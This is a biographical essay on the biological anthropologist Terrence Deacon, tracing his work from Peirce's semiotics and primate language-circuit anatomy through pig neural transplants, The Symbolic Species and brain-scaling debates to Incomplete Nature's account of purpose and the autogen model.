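# Terrence Deacon's career, from brain anatomy to the question of meaning in AI

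## Training in philosophy and neuroscience, and the Boston laboratories (1970s to 2002)

Terrence Deacon (born 1950) is an American biological anthropologist and neuroscientist, now emeritus at the University of California, Berkeley. He has worked on how human brains came to handle language and, later, on how meaning could arise in a physical world. People who write about AI cite him because he has a detailed theory of what it takes for a word to refer to something, and because he argues that current AI systems simulate intelligence without having it. The theory is much older than the present debate about AI. It grew out of the work of a philosopher he read as an undergraduate and some twenty years of laboratory work in and around Boston.

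### Peirce's three kinds of sign

The philosopher was Charles Sanders Peirce, an American who wrote in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Peirce formalized semiotics, the study of how signs come to stand for things, and sorted signs by what connects them to those things. An icon refers by likeness, like a smiling face typed with a colon and a bracket. An index refers by a physical connection or a regular correlation, as when a cough indicates the state of the person coughing. A symbol refers by shared convention, as most words do.

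Deacon likes to use smoke to explain the difference between an icon, an index and a symbol, as he did for the podcaster Nick Jikomes. Smoke looks like cloud, so it can serve as an icon of cloud. It comes from something burning, so it is also an index of fire. When the cardinals meet in the Vatican to elect a pope, their smoke is also a symbol. Dark smoke means that they have voted without reaching a decision, and white smoke means that they have chosen. Nobody could work out those meanings by examining the smoke, because they depend entirely on people agreeing how to read it.

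Deacon thinks the common definition of "symbol" as "arbitrary sign" is too loose. His counterexample is a laboratory rat that learns to press a button for water when a light comes on. The link between light and water is entirely arbitrary, since the experimenter invented it, but the rat has learned a correlation, so the light is an index. If the light keeps coming on and no water follows, the association decays. People, by contrast, can go on using a word fluently for years without encountering the thing it names. Deacon's dog gets excited when it hears "walk" because the word goes with something that is about to happen. Deacon thinks the dog cannot understand the word as a remark about yesterday's walk, or about one that might never take place.

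On this account, both a symbol's form and its way of referring are conventional. Interpreting a symbol must therefore require more than the ability to learn correlations, which animal brains have in abundance. Deacon calls the required ability an "interpretive competence", and in much of his early research he tried to find out what in the human brain provides it.

### From cybernetics to anatomy

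In the 1970s Deacon was interested in systems theory, information theory and cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and living things. The main influence on him was Gregory Bateson, an anthropologist who had applied cybernetic ideas to minds and societies. Deacon was then "sort of tricked into reading" Peirce, he said in *How Abstractions Impact Ecological Crisis with Terrence Deacon (Part 1)*, an episode of the podcast *Hunger for Wholeness*. He found that Peirce had already asked the questions that the cyberneticists were skipping. Information theory measures how far a signal narrows down the possibilities. It doesn't cover what the signal is about or whether it matters to anybody, which were Peirce's subjects. Deacon spent a year on them and wrote his undergraduate thesis on Peirce at Western Washington University, when, as he remembers it, hardly anyone paid attention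 to Peirce's theory of signs.

Deacon went to Harvard to read Peirce's unpublished papers, which were in a library there. He had sent his thesis to Israel Scheffler, a philosopher of education who had written on Peirce and the other American pragmatists, and Scheffler took him on as a graduate student. Willard Van Orman Quine and Hilary Putnam, two of the leading American philosophers of the time, were also at Harvard. By Deacon's account, they influenced him mainly through disagreements that pushed him elsewhere. He never got to Peirce's papers and, disillusioned, left philosophy for the neurosciences.

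He also took a master's degree in education at Harvard. In an interview with Preosti, Russo and colleagues (2020), *The Human Brain and the Evolution of Language*, he attributed both that degree and his turn to the neurology of language partly to his interest in Peirce. He had already worked for years as a histologist, preparing thin slices of tissue for the microscope, and Harvard Medical School and MIT both had strong neuroscience programmes, so the change of field was less abrupt than it sounds. He continued to pursue his old question, reasoning that if humans have language and no other species comes close, something in the human brain must be different, and a careful enough study of the anatomy should show what.

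### The thesis: language circuits in a monkey

Deacon received a PhD in biological anthropology from Harvard in 1984. His adviser was the anthropologist Irven DeVore, but his research was in neuroanatomy, and he did much of his training for it at MIT. His thesis was titled *Connections of the Inferior Periarcuate Area in the Brain of Macaca fascicularis: An Experimental and Comparative Investigation of Language Circuitry and Its Evolution*. *Macaca fascicularis* is the crab-eating macaque, and the periarcuate area is the cortex around the arcuate sulcus, a curved groove in its frontal lobe.

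The choice of that groove goes back to nineteenth-century research on language disorders. In the 1860s Paul Broca showed that damage low in the left frontal lobe could take away a person's speech. In 1874 Carl Wernicke linked a different language disorder to damage further back, in the temporal lobe, and proposed that the two areas exchange information through connecting fibres. The arcuate sulcus lies in the part of the monkey's brain where anatomists look for a counterpart to Broca's area. If language depends on special wiring between the front and back of the brain, one might expect monkeys to lack it.

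In *Holism and associationism in neuropsychology*, a chapter first published in 1989 and reissued in 2021, Deacon explained that new tracing methods in the 1970s had revealed a great deal about the brains of monkeys, cats and rats, but human circuits could not be studied in the same detail. Anatomists had to infer human circuits from those of other mammals, relying on how similar mammalian brains are in their cells and connections.

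The tracer he used joins a protein from wheat germ to an enzyme from horseradish. The experimenter injects a little into one patch of cortex. Nerve cells there take it up and carry it along their axons, the long fibres that reach other cells. Axons arriving from elsewhere also take it up and carry it back to the cells they grew from. After a short wait, the experimenter kills the animal, slices the brain and adds chemicals that the enzyme turns into a visible deposit. The deposit shows where the patch sends signals and where it receives them from.

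The journal paper from this work, *Cortical connections of the inferior arcuate sulcus cortex in the macaque brain* (1992), reports injections in four macaques. The two banks of the groove face each other across a narrow gap but had different connections. The rear bank connected with the motor areas and the inferior parietal cortex, and only sparsely with the prefrontal cortex. The front bank had no connections with the motor areas. It connected with several prefrontal areas and with the superior temporal gyrus, where the cortex processes sound. The lower front-bank injection labelled much of that auditory region and nothing in the parietal lobe. Anatomists already knew of prefrontal areas that receive auditory input, but Deacon's was the first demonstration of a region in the lower frontal cortex devoted chiefly to hearing. This region lies next to areas that move the vocal muscles and is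 linked to midline areas involved in vocalization in both monkeys and humans.

The macaque has a frontal area that brings hearing and voice together, which is roughly what one would hope to find in a forerunner of Broca's area, although macaques do not talk. Four monkeys is a small sample, though each brain in a tracing study yields a whole map. The comparison with people is weaker, because Deacon could see the monkeys' connections under the microscope but had to infer the human ones. Later anatomists support his view. They traced links from the parietal and temporal lobes to the macaque counterparts of both parts of Broca's area, and concluded that these circuits are older than language.

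Deacon later described the result as a failure to find what he had set out to find. The monkey's connections were homologous to those of the human language areas, meaning that both species inherited them from a common ancestor. Humans had no new areas and no new kinds of connection. In *The neural circuitry underlying primate calls and human language* (1992), he argued that calls and speech depend mostly on different brain structures, with the lower prefrontal cortex as the critical link between the two systems. A monkey's call is therefore unlikely to be a rudimentary word, even though monkeys have much of the neural circuitry that people use for words.

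In *Why a Brain Capable of Language Evolved Only Once*, Deacon (1996) argued that complexity cannot be what keeps other species from evolving language. Five or ten words and a grammar no richer than a toddler's two-word combinations would count as a language, yet no other species has evolved even that. This counts against the idea that monkeys have the circuit and lack only the brainpower for something so complicated. The differences he could find between human and monkey brains were in their proportions, and he based his explanation on them in *The Symbolic Species* (1997).

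### Pig neurons in rat brains

Deacon taught at Harvard from 1984 to 1992 and at Boston University from 1992 to 2002. From 1992 to 2000 he was also a research associate at Harvard Medical School and at McLean Hospital, an affiliated psychiatric hospital. In 1996 he was an associate professor of biological anthropology at Boston University and a lecturer in psychiatry at Harvard. In McLean's neuroregeneration laboratory, he worked with the neuroscientist Ole Isacson on fetal neural transplantation, which means placing immature nerve cells from a fetus into another brain, sometimes that of another species.

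The medical aim was to find replacement cells for people with Parkinson's disease, who lose the midbrain neurons that supply dopamine to the striatum, a deep structure involved in controlling movement. Deacon also wanted to explain how brains came to differ between species, and for that he needed to know how a growing axon finds its target. Grafting cells from one species into another was a good way to study this. If pig cells follow a wiring plan specific to pigs, their axons should fail to reach the right targets in a rat's brain.

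Deacon expected that they would not get lost, for reasons he set out in *Evolutionary Perspectives on Language and Brain Plasticity* (2000). Genes hold far too little information to specify every connection in a large brain, so development overproduces cells and branches and lets them compete. When embryologists removed the muscles that a group of motor neurons would have served, more of those neurons died, and when they grafted on an extra limb, more survived. The neuroscientist Dennis O'Leary moved pieces of immature cortex from one place to another in rats and found that each piece grew the connections typical of its new position. In the blind mole rat, which has only vestigial eyes, hearing and touch occupy the cortex that other rodents use for sight. Wiring of this kind needs only rough, general-purpose signals to get started, and there is little selection pressure for such signals to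 differ between species.

Galpern, Burns and colleagues, including Deacon and Isacson, tested the medical half of the idea in *Xenotransplantation of porcine fetal ventral mesencephalon in a rat model* (1996). They took rats in which a toxin had destroyed the dopamine supply to the striatum and implanted dopamine neurons there from pig fetuses 27 days into gestation. Some of the rats received cyclosporine, a drug that suppresses immune rejection. The researchers measured recovery by how much the rats circled after a dose of amphetamine, since a rat short of dopamine on one side of its brain walks in circles after taking the drug and circles less as the balance returns. Circling fell and stayed down in the rats on cyclosporine, but returned after a while in the others. Rats with more surviving pig dopamine neurons recovered better, which is good evidence that the graft itself was responsible.

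The pig axons also grew to the rat equivalents of their normal targets, and could do so even from an unusual starting point. As Deacon described it, pig cortex cells sent axons to the rat's striatum and midbrain, striatum cells sent them to the midbrain but not the cortex, and midbrain cells sent them to the striatum and cortex. The axons reached the right structure but not the right spot within it, though this was enough to restore lost functions.

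Deacon, Whatley and colleagues (1999) tested whether such axons made real contacts. They took fetal pig cells from the septum, a region that normally sends axons to the hippocampus, and put them into the hippocampus of rats that had lost those axons or were more than 18 months old. They then stained the tissue with antibodies that react to pig proteins but not rat proteins, so any stained fibre had to come from the graft. Deacon told Preosti and colleagues that electron microscopy confirmed direct synapses between pig and rat neurons.

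In the same interview he said that the pig cells had done better than rat cells. An adult brain impedes growing axons. A rat neuron matures in about a week, which is too short for its axon to reach its target. A pig neuron takes months, and its axon is still growing when it arrives. The signals that guide the axons are the same in both animals and are still present in the adult. Isacson and Deacon had made the general point in *Neural transplantation studies reveal the brain's capacity for continuous reconstruction* (1997) that donor tissue with a long period of axon growth can follow these persisting cues to distant targets.

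The timing explanation is persuasive, but the claim that pig cells work better than rat cells is less well supported. Galpern and colleagues compared pig grafts with and without cyclosporine, not pig donors with rat donors, and in 2000 Deacon wrote only that he and Isacson had expected grafts between species to work nearly as well as grafts within one. Slow growth should matter most when the graft is far from its target, and much less when a surgeon puts the cells directly into the striatum.

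Deacon thought that if human fetal neurons were transplanted into a patient, their axons would stop growing before they had covered the distance required in a brain as large as ours. The ideal donor would be an animal whose brain grows even more slowly, such as a whale, but he doubted that anyone would raise whales for transplants.

### The trials in patients

Surgeons put pig cells into people in 1995 and 1996, in a first trial conducted by the biotechnology company Diacrin, which later partnered with Genzyme. One patient died some months after the operation, and Deacon did the anatomical work on the brain. He was first author of the resulting 1997 paper in *Nature Medicine*, which reported that pig neurons had survived in a person with Parkinson's disease. *Porcine xenografts in Parkinson's disease and Huntington's disease patients* (2000) reports that only "some" of the cells were still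 there after seven months.

That report also gives the early clinical results. Ten patients with Parkinson's disease had each received 12 million cells on one side of the brain. A year later, their scores on the standard rating scale, taken when their medication had worn off, were 19% better on average, and several patients had improved by more than 30%. Twelve patients with Huntington's disease, who received cells for the striatum, showed no change in their ability to function. Nathan Seppa, in *Pig-cell grafts ease symptoms of Parkinson's*, reported that three of the Parkinson's patients had improved dramatically and three moderately, while four were unchanged or slightly worse. Brain scans showed no extra dopamine, even in the patients who had improved most.

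The first patient was among the successes. Deacon recalled that the man had spent his recent years mostly in a bed or a chair, but some months after the operation he could get up and walk, and even tried to play golf. Deacon also said that the patients' bodies eventually rejected all the grafts. When Seppa wrote, the company's Jonathan Dinsmore said that no patient had shown obvious rejection. Both statements can be true, since a graft can fail slowly and without outward signs.

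Everyone in that trial knew who had received cells, and people with Parkinson's disease often improve after sham surgery, in which nothing is implanted. Dinsmore doubted that this could explain the gains. The next trial tested whether it could, with 18 severely affected patients, a placebo group, and a plan to give four times as many cells. BioCentury's *NeuroCell-PD fails in Phase II* (2001) reported that both groups had improved after 18 months, and that the difference between them on the rating scale fell short of the trial's goal. The groups also did not differ significantly in movement skills or in the investigators' overall ratings. Eighteen patients are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but the 19% gain in the first trial can no longer count as evidence for the cells, because patients who didn't receive them also improved.

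Transplants of human fetal cells also had problems. The review *Fooling Mother Nature* describes involuntary movements in some recipients, masses or cysts in a few, and signs that Parkinson's disease can spread into the grafted tissue.

Since then researchers have turned to dopamine neurons grown from stem cells. In April 2025 two teams published small trials of donor cells in *Nature*. Viviane Tabar and colleagues treated 12 patients with cells derived from human embryonic stem cells, and Nobukatsu Sawamoto and colleagues in Kyoto treated seven with cells derived from reprogrammed adult cells. Both found the procedure safe so far, and scans pointed to new dopamine production, which the pig cells had never shown. Neither trial had a sham-surgery group, so it is still unknown whether the new cells work better than sham surgery, as the pig cells did not. In 2020 Deacon thought that transplantation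 was probably not going to be the answer for Parkinson's disease, but he later told Jikomes that he expected it to become the main approach, with stem cells developed from the patient's own body.

The failure in patients does not weaken the evidence about evolution from the rat experiments. The ancestors of pigs and rats diverged more than 65 million years ago, yet a pig axon can still find its way around a rat's brain. Monkeys and humans are much more closely related. If the guidance signals have hardly changed in all that time, it is not surprising that Deacon's thesis identified no new connections in the human language areas. Deacon concluded that even language may have needed only slight changes to existing developmental instructions. Changing the relative size of two brain regions, or how long they keep growing, alters which axons win the competition for targets, and so can rewire a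 brain without new wiring instructions.

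## The Symbolic Species and the evolution of the human brain (1990 to 2010)

By the time he wrote *The Symbolic Species* (1997), Deacon knew from his own tracing work that monkeys have most of the circuitry people use for language. That made it harder to explain why only people have languages. He told Jikomes about visiting a class of second- or third-graders and arguing that animals communicate but do not have language. One girl suggested that animals have simple languages and people have a complicated one. Deacon realized that she had described what a biologist ought to expect, since evolution usually proceeds by small steps. He therefore needed to explain why other species lack even a toddler's grammar.

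### From indices to symbols

His explanation is that animals learn each word as a separate association, so however many they learn, they don't acquire a language. The dog that gets excited at "walk" has learned one such association, an index. In the extracts on New Learning Online's *Deacon on the Symbolic Species*, Deacon points out that an animal can learn several words without any of them much affecting the others, whereas every word in a human language has particular relations to the rest. He illustrates this with the boy who cried wolf. After enough false alarms, the villagers stop treating "wolf" as a sign that a wolf is near, so the word no longer works as an index, but they still know what it means. Deacon says this is because words point to other words as well as to objects, and the links between words preserve a word's meaning when its link to the object lapses.

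Chimpanzees can get further than dogs, and the book discusses two of them, Sherman and Austin, at length. Researchers in Atlanta taught them to communicate by pressing keys marked with lexigrams, arbitrary shapes that stood for foods, tools and actions. The chimpanzees learned pairs such as "give" with a solid food and "pour" with a drink. At first they also pressed keys in combinations that made no sense, and the trainers needed a great many trials to teach them which pairings got no result. After that, Sherman and Austin could pair a new food's lexigram correctly almost at once. Deacon concluded that they had learned how the lexigrams relate to one another and could fit a new one into those relations.

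This counts against any claim that only humans can use symbols. But it fits Deacon's theory, because the first symbol users must have had brains not much better prepared for symbols than a chimpanzee's.

A bonobo named Kanzi learned lexigrams by watching, without drills. The Atlanta team was trying to teach them to his adoptive mother, Matata, who learned very little, partly because the infant Kanzi kept climbing over her and the keyboard. When the researchers tested Kanzi, he already had a large vocabulary. Matata was also a bonobo, which counted against their first guess that bonobos were better at this than chimpanzees. Deacon thinks that Kanzi's immaturity helped him, as it helps human children. But the keyboard had also begun to speak each word aloud, and learning by watching was more natural than drilling, so we can't separate the effect of Kanzi's age from the effect of how he learned.

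Learners also need icons and indices before they can build symbols, because nobody can explain a convention in words to someone who has no words. Deacon holds that children's first words, at about a year old, work as indices. For the same reason, he imagines that the earliest symbolic communication was more like ritual than speech. At a wedding, for example, people gather and act out a change that nobody can see, and the whole community learns who will now have obligations to whom.

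### Language as a beaver dam

Deacon argues that once some of our ancestors used symbols, symbols became part of the environment in which their descendants had to survive. He told David Boulton in the Children of the Code interview *The Co-evolution of Language and the Brain* that language is "our beaver dam". Beavers' dams create ponds, and over many generations natural selection has given beavers bodies suited to ponds. Biologists call this niche construction. In the human case, people who learned symbols slightly more easily did better. Their descendants could use slightly more complex symbols, which made ease of learning even more valuable. Deacon thinks this process went on for about two million years and produced small changes throughout the brain, affecting memory, attention, vocal control and the ability to read other people's intentions, but no single language organ.

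Languages were changing too, and much faster than brains. A language lasts only if each generation of children can learn it, so forms that small children find hard tend to drop out. Deacon argued that children seem to know the rules in advance because the languages that survived are the ones that suit children. Noam Chomsky, one of his teachers, had instead attributed children's success to an innate universal grammar. Mathematics is also symbolic, but it has not had to be easy for small children to learn. Listeners have to decode a sentence as they hear it, whereas a mathematician can study an equation for weeks. Deacon also cites the failure of Esperanto to catch on, but this is a weaker example because languages spread through trade, schooling and conquest as well as ease of learning.

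Later research supports him here. *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty* (2018) reviews a substantial body of work on how linguistic systems change as people learn and use them, and treats this process as a possible source of some of language's basic structure.

Deacon's case for a long co-evolution is less secure. In *Rethinking the natural selection of human language* (2010), an essay for the National Humanities Center, he reasoned that if language were only about 100,000 years old, it would depend on a few recent genetic changes, and small genetic defects or a poor learning environment should easily disrupt it. In fact, children acquire language under quite difficult conditions, and it draws on much of the forebrain. But Deacon also says in the essay that languages have adapted to brains more than brains have to languages. If so, language could be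 fairly young and still be easy to learn and hard to disrupt, because it had adapted to existing brains.

### How brains scale with bodies

The human brain is obviously unusual in its size. Deacon had worked on brain size well before the book, and in the 77-page *Rethinking mammalian brain evolution* (1990) he rejected the old idea that brains evolve by adding new parts to existing ones. He returned to the subject with Andrew Halley in a 2017 chapter on encephalization, the size of a species' brain compared with what its body size predicts.

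Among mammals, brain size rises roughly as body size to the power 2/3, just as the surface of a ball grows with its volume. A 20-gram mouse has a 0.8-gram brain, according to the 4% figure that Deacon gave Preosti and colleagues. A 67.5-kilogram mammal is 3,375 times as heavy. The cube root of 3,375 is 15, and 15 squared is 225, so by this rule its brain should weigh 225 × 0.8 = 180 grams, less than 0.3% of its body weight. A person of that weight has a brain of about 1,350 grams, or 2% of body weight, which is seven and a half times the predicted size.

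Deacon divides this excess into two factors. Monkeys and apes have about twice as much brain as other mammals their size, and humans have about three times as much as a typical primate our size. Multiplying the two gives six, which is close enough given how rough the percentages are.

Monkeys and apes have large brains relative to their bodies because their bodies grow slowly. In the womb, the brains of humans, macaques, cats and pigs grow at essentially the same rate, but human and macaque bodies grow more slowly than those of cats and pigs. Human brains also grow for longer than those of other primates. For about the first year after birth, a baby's brain goes on developing as though it were still in the womb and belonged to a much bigger animal. If brain size scales with body weight to the power 2/3, a brain three times the usual size goes with a body 5.2 times as heavy, or about 350 kilograms.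 Deacon himself pictures a primate eight to ten feet tall and weighing half a ton.

The timing of the disproportion matters. A chihuahua can have a larger brain relative to its body than a person, yet it seems no cleverer than other dogs. It develops like any other dog in the womb, and its body stops growing early, after birth, when most of the brain's wiring is already in place. In primates, brain and body are out of proportion from the time axons first grow toward their targets.

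### Why people can control their voices

In his 2000 paper on brain plasticity, Deacon applied this to the nerves that control the voice. In a young mammal, axons from the cerebral cortex send branches to all the brain-stem cell clusters that drive the muscles of the face, jaw, tongue and larynx. In cats and rats, axons from nearby brain-stem cells displace these branches, and the cortex keeps only indirect control. Monkeys and apes have a larger forebrain relative to the brain stem, and their cortex keeps direct connections for the face, jaw and tongue, but not for the larynx. In humans, the cortex expanded further while the brain stem stayed at roughly chimpanzee proportions, and the cortex kept a connection for the larynx as well. People can therefore time their voices precisely to the movements of their lips and tongues.

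Evidence from brain damage fits this. Damage to the lower motor cortex can leave a person unable to speak but still able to laugh and sob. A monkey with cortical damage may have paralysed mouth muscles and still make its calls. But there is no proof that changed proportions caused the new connection. Deacon acknowledged that he had no direct evidence of this even for the step from other mammals to primates, and natural selection could have favoured a link to the larynx in some other way.

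### The dispute over the prefrontal cortex

The same reasoning led Deacon to the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobe. Sensory and motor areas have fairly direct links to the body, so body size limits how much cortex they take up. The prefrontal cortex has the least direct links and matures late, so in a brain too large for its body, it should take up the extra cortex.

Deacon also thought that symbol learning needed a large prefrontal cortex. This region helps people keep several possibilities in mind and hold back an obvious response. A learner needs similar abilities to stop treating words as separate signals and notice how they relate to one another. In the book he called symbolic reference the "prime mover" of the region's enlargement. This explanation competes to some extent with the one about surplus cortex, because if extra cortex goes to the prefrontal region automatically,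 selection pressure from language is less necessary to explain the enlargement.

Critics quote the book as putting the human prefrontal cortex some 200% above its expected size. Taken literally, that is triple the expected size, though people often write "200% larger" when they mean double. Either would be a very large difference, and several teams failed to find one that large.

In 2002, Katerina Semendeferi and her colleagues published brain scans of 15 great apes, four lesser apes, five monkeys and ten people. According to Scientific American's *Brain Study Casts Doubt on Theory of How Human Intelligence Evolved*, they found the human frontal cortex to be as large as expected for a primate brain of that size. This left open whether the prefrontal region is unusually large, because the frontal cortex also includes motor areas, and small motor areas could offset a large prefrontal region.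 Barton and Venditti (2013), in *Human frontal lobes are not relatively large*, used five independent data sets to look at specific frontal regions as well, and also found the sizes one would expect from the rest of the brain. Gabi and colleagues (2016), in *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons*, counted cells and found that the prefrontal region holds about 8% of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates.

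Other measurements favour Deacon. Schoenemann, Sheehan and Glotzer (2005), in *Prefrontal white matter volume is disproportionately larger in humans*, scanned 46 brains from 11 primate species. They found that the largest relative difference between humans and the other primates was in prefrontal white matter, the bundles of axons beneath the cortex. This is interesting for a theory about connections, although Gabi and colleagues reported that human prefrontal white matter has the volume expected for the number of neurons. Passingham and Smaers (2014), in *Is the Prefrontal Cortex Especially Enlarged in the Human Brain?*, measured prefrontal cortex relative to primary visual cortex and found more of it in humans than expected from the pattern in other primates.

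The most useful figures come from *Quantitative assessment of prefrontal cortex in humans relative to nonhuman primates* (Donahue and colleagues, 2018), which defined the prefrontal cortex by cell structure and function because an older anatomical landmark missed part of it, especially in humans. The prefrontal share of the cortex's grey matter was 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees and up to 1.9 times as large as in macaques. For white matter, the ratios were 1.7 and 2.4. Older estimates for grey matter were higher. *The prefrontal cortex*, a review of the region from monkeys to humans, cites Korbinian Brodmann's early-twentieth-century figures of 29% of the cortical surface in humans and 17% in chimpanzees, a ratio of 1.7. In 2025, *Enlargement of the human prefrontal cortex and brain mentalizing network* again reported a significantly larger prefrontal cortex in humans than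 in chimpanzees.

These results conflict less than they seem to. If the prefrontal share rises with brain size in all primates, humans will have a larger share than chimpanzees simply because human brains are larger. Donahue's ratios could then be correct even if the human brain follows the general primate trend, as Barton and Venditti claim. Researchers still dispute whether humans exceed that trend, and the answer depends on which part of the brain is used for comparison. These measurements don't support a human prefrontal share even twice the chimpanzee's.

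Deacon still defends the argument about surplus cortex, but he told Jikomes that "we have not fully resolved this". Most of his theory doesn't depend on a giant prefrontal cortex, since it relies on many small changes spread across the brain. Without one, though, he would have to give up the claim that the prefrontal cortex shows the effect of symbols most clearly.

### How readers received the book

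Anthropologists liked *The Symbolic Species*. David Pilbeam of Harvard called it "an extraordinary achievement", and in 2005 it won the J. I. Staley Prize for anthropology books, which CARTA's *Terrence Deacon* lists among his distinctions. A reviewer in Anthropoetics, a journal on the origins of language and culture, had long considered it the most intelligent scientific work on how human language began.

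Researchers on language were more divided. Some objected that symbols cannot be what separates humans from other animals, because most species can learn arbitrary associations, and that syntax is what needs explaining. Deacon had already answered the first point with his example of the rat and the light, and the objection does not answer his question about why animals have no languages. Mark Turner, who studies language and thought, reviewed the book favourably but disagrees with Deacon about what evolved. Commenting on Deacon's 2010 essay, he argued that natural selection never acted on language as such. In his view, humans evolved an advanced capacity for combining concepts, which he calls blending, and language was one of several abilities that followed from it.

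The political scientist Francis Fukuyama wrote in The American Interest's *Symbolic Animals* (2012) that he wished he had known the book while writing *The Origins of Political Order*. He also noted, fairly, that Deacon does not claim to understand how the transition to symbols, or to human consciousness, happened. The ratchet explains how symbol use could have improved once it existed, but explains much less about how it started.

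### Relaxed selection

Part of that difficulty is that language depends on many cortical systems that evolved for other purposes, and natural selection can improve how they work together in language only if they already work together to some degree. In 2010, Deacon addressed this problem in *A role for relaxed selection in the evolution of the language capacity*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and in his essay for the National Humanities Center.

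Relaxed selection is the weakening of natural selection on a trait once something else does the trait's job. Deacon's main example is the Bengalese finch, a cage bird descended from the white-rumped munia. In the wild, the munia's song helps it attract mates, defend territory and recognize its own species, so selection removes mutations that disturb the song. Breeders chose the captive birds for their colouring, not their song, so mutations that loosened the innate song pattern no longer did any harm and could accumulate. The main motor centre for song then had less control over what the bird sang, and hearing, attention and social experience could influence the song. The domestic finch now has a more complex song than its wild relative and learns songs more readily.

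Darwin had proposed that language grew out of something like birdsong, through competition for mates. Deacon rejects this because sexual selection usually makes the sexes differ, as with peacocks' tails, and men and women differ very little in language ability. He also cites the finch, whose song became more elaborate when breeders took over the choice of mates.

Deacon sees signs of a similar loosening in people. Humans have fewer innate calls than chimpanzees, and those that remain, such as laughter and sobbing, mostly need strong emotion to trigger them. Babies babble when they are calm, combining sounds with hardly any innate restriction on their order. When the voice is free of fixed emotional triggers, many brain systems can influence it at once, and a speaker can attach its sounds to anything. The 1997 account attributed the brain's evolution mainly to the demands of language, which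 selected for better symbol learners. In the 2010 version, a loss of innate control first brings the different systems together, and selection then refines the combination. This also strengthens his earlier doubt that words developed out of innate calls.

One weakness of the comparison is that the cause of relaxed selection is known for the finch, which people caged and fed, but not for humans. Deacon suggests that our ancestors domesticated themselves through symbolic culture, but they would have needed some symbols already to have such a culture. Relaxed selection may also be only half of what domestication does. *Self domestication and the evolution of language* (2018) uses the same finch, along with the domestic dog, to explain how social learning and sensitivity to others' intentions could have arisen. It gives equal weight to selection for a tamer temperament, which plays little part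 in Deacon's version.

Deacon has since widened the idea. In *Human Variability and the Origins and Evolution of Language* (2017), he connected relaxed selection with gene duplication, in which a spare copy of a gene can change because the original still performs its function. He is writing a book on this subject, *Falling Up: How Inverse Darwinism Catalyzes Evolution*, which he discussed in Hunger for Wholeness' *How to "Fall Up" into a Collective Future with Terrence Deacon*. He also gave a public talk on the subject, Wonderfest's *Inverse Darwinism* (2024).

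His example there is haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. As he tells it, the gene for myoglobin, which holds oxygen in muscle, was duplicated, and one copy changed until its protein could dissolve in blood. Further duplication produced the alpha and beta forms, and two of each now join into a four-part molecule that takes up and releases oxygen more efficiently than one part could. Later copies of the beta gene gave the fetus a haemoglobin that binds oxygen more strongly than its mother's, so it can draw oxygen from her blood. Deacon calls this falling up because each gain began with a spare copy that was free to vary. The drawback is that the parts come to depend on one another. He thinks the same happened when people began to rely on writing and had less need to memorize long poems.

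## Berkeley and Incomplete Nature: a physical account of purpose (2002 to 2024)

Deacon moved to the University of California, Berkeley, in 2002. He taught anthropology, later chaired the department, and belonged to the cognitive science faculty. CARTA also lists him as a researcher at the Helen Wills Neuroscience Institute. He kept studying brain evolution, but the transplant experiments had ended when he left Boston, and he told Jikomes that his work in California became much more theoretical.

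*The Symbolic Species* explained how people came to use symbols, but it assumed that animals could already interpret icons and indices. Smoke, like anything else, is an icon, an index or a symbol only if something interprets it as one, so Deacon next asked how the first interpreter could have arisen from chemistry.

Other researchers were working on this in biosemiotics, the study of signs in living things. In 2009 Deacon published a set of theses on the subject with Kalevi Kull, Claus Emmeche, Jesper Hoffmeyer and Frederik Stjernfelt. They argued that sign use began with life. Deacon's own theory later included Hoffmeyer's idea of semiotic scaffolding, in which simple sign processes support more complex ones. Deacon was also critical of the field, and in *Steps to a science of biosemiotics* (2015) he accepted part of Marcello Barbieri's charge that biosemiotics could not be reconciled with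 science. He thought the remedy was to describe a physical system that interprets something through ordinary chemistry alone.

### Absence as constraint

He had attempted this in *Incomplete Nature*, a 670-page book published in November 2011. It begins with the meaning of a sentence, which can change what a reader does even though it is not the marks on the page, the sounds they stand for or the activity in the reader's brain. Purposes are odd in the same way, because someone driving across town is guided by a situation that doesn't exist yet. In *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality* (2023), Deacon and García-Valdecasas recall that Spinoza thought explanations by purpose turned nature upside down by treating an effect as a cause.

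Deacon avoids this problem by treating absence as constraint, a limit on what the parts of a system do. He explained this to Jikomes using the example of a machine. Its parts can make only some movements, and if someone loosens the screws so that the parts move more freely, the machine stops working. Its function therefore depends on what its parts are prevented from doing. The same is true of a body, whose chemistry is restricted to a small fraction of the possible reactions. After death the other reactions begin, and the body decays.

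Constraints also explain how energy does work. Hot gas expands in all directions, but in a cylinder it can only push the piston. Deacon takes from the biologist Stuart Kauffman the observation that it takes constraints to get work out of energy and work to make constraints. An organism has to make its own constraints, but people make the constraints in a machine, and the machine's purpose is theirs. Deacon later applied this point about machines to computers.

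### Why self-organization is not enough

Self-organization can produce constraints that nobody made. Deacon's usual example is the whirlpool over a bath drain. Water molecules that had been moving at random begin to circle together, and according to Deacon this empties the bath faster, so the whirlpool uses up the water that sustains it. The example is questionable, since a whirlpool with air at its centre leaves less room for water in the drain and can slow the flow. Heated oil is a better example. When a shallow layer is hot enough underneath, it divides into regular hexagonal cells of rising and sinking liquid. These carry heat upward faster than conduction would, which reduces the temperature difference that drives them.

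Deacon and García-Valdecasas reject the view, held by many theorists, that life is a complicated form of self-organization, because a living thing has to keep going and self-organizing processes hasten their own end. They add that a convection cell has no "self" that produces its order, since its form comes from the heating and the liquid, and that it can copy its form into new material only by disturbing the liquid next to it.

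In *Incomplete Nature*, Deacon distinguishes three levels of dynamics. Homeodynamics is the evening-out of differences, as when a hot drink cools. Morphodynamics is self-organization, which appears when something keeps pushing a system away from that even state. Teleodynamics appears when two self-organizing processes each supply the conditions the other needs and keep the other from running to completion. Deacon argues that purpose begins at this third level.

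### How the autogen works

Deacon had published a model of such a system in 2006. He first called it an autocell, then renamed it an autogen because it need not resemble a cell. In *How Molecules Became Signs* (2021), he describes it as a virus that needs no host. An ordinary virus, such as polio, is a protein shell around RNA or DNA, and it depends on a host cell to make more of both. The autogen has a shell but no RNA or DNA, and it makes its parts through a much simpler process.

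That process is reciprocal catalysis. A catalyst is a molecule that speeds up a reaction without itself changing. In the autogen, catalyst F converts a raw material into catalyst C, and catalyst C converts another raw material into F. Each makes more of the other, so their numbers grow quickly until the raw materials run out or the catalysts drift too far apart to meet.

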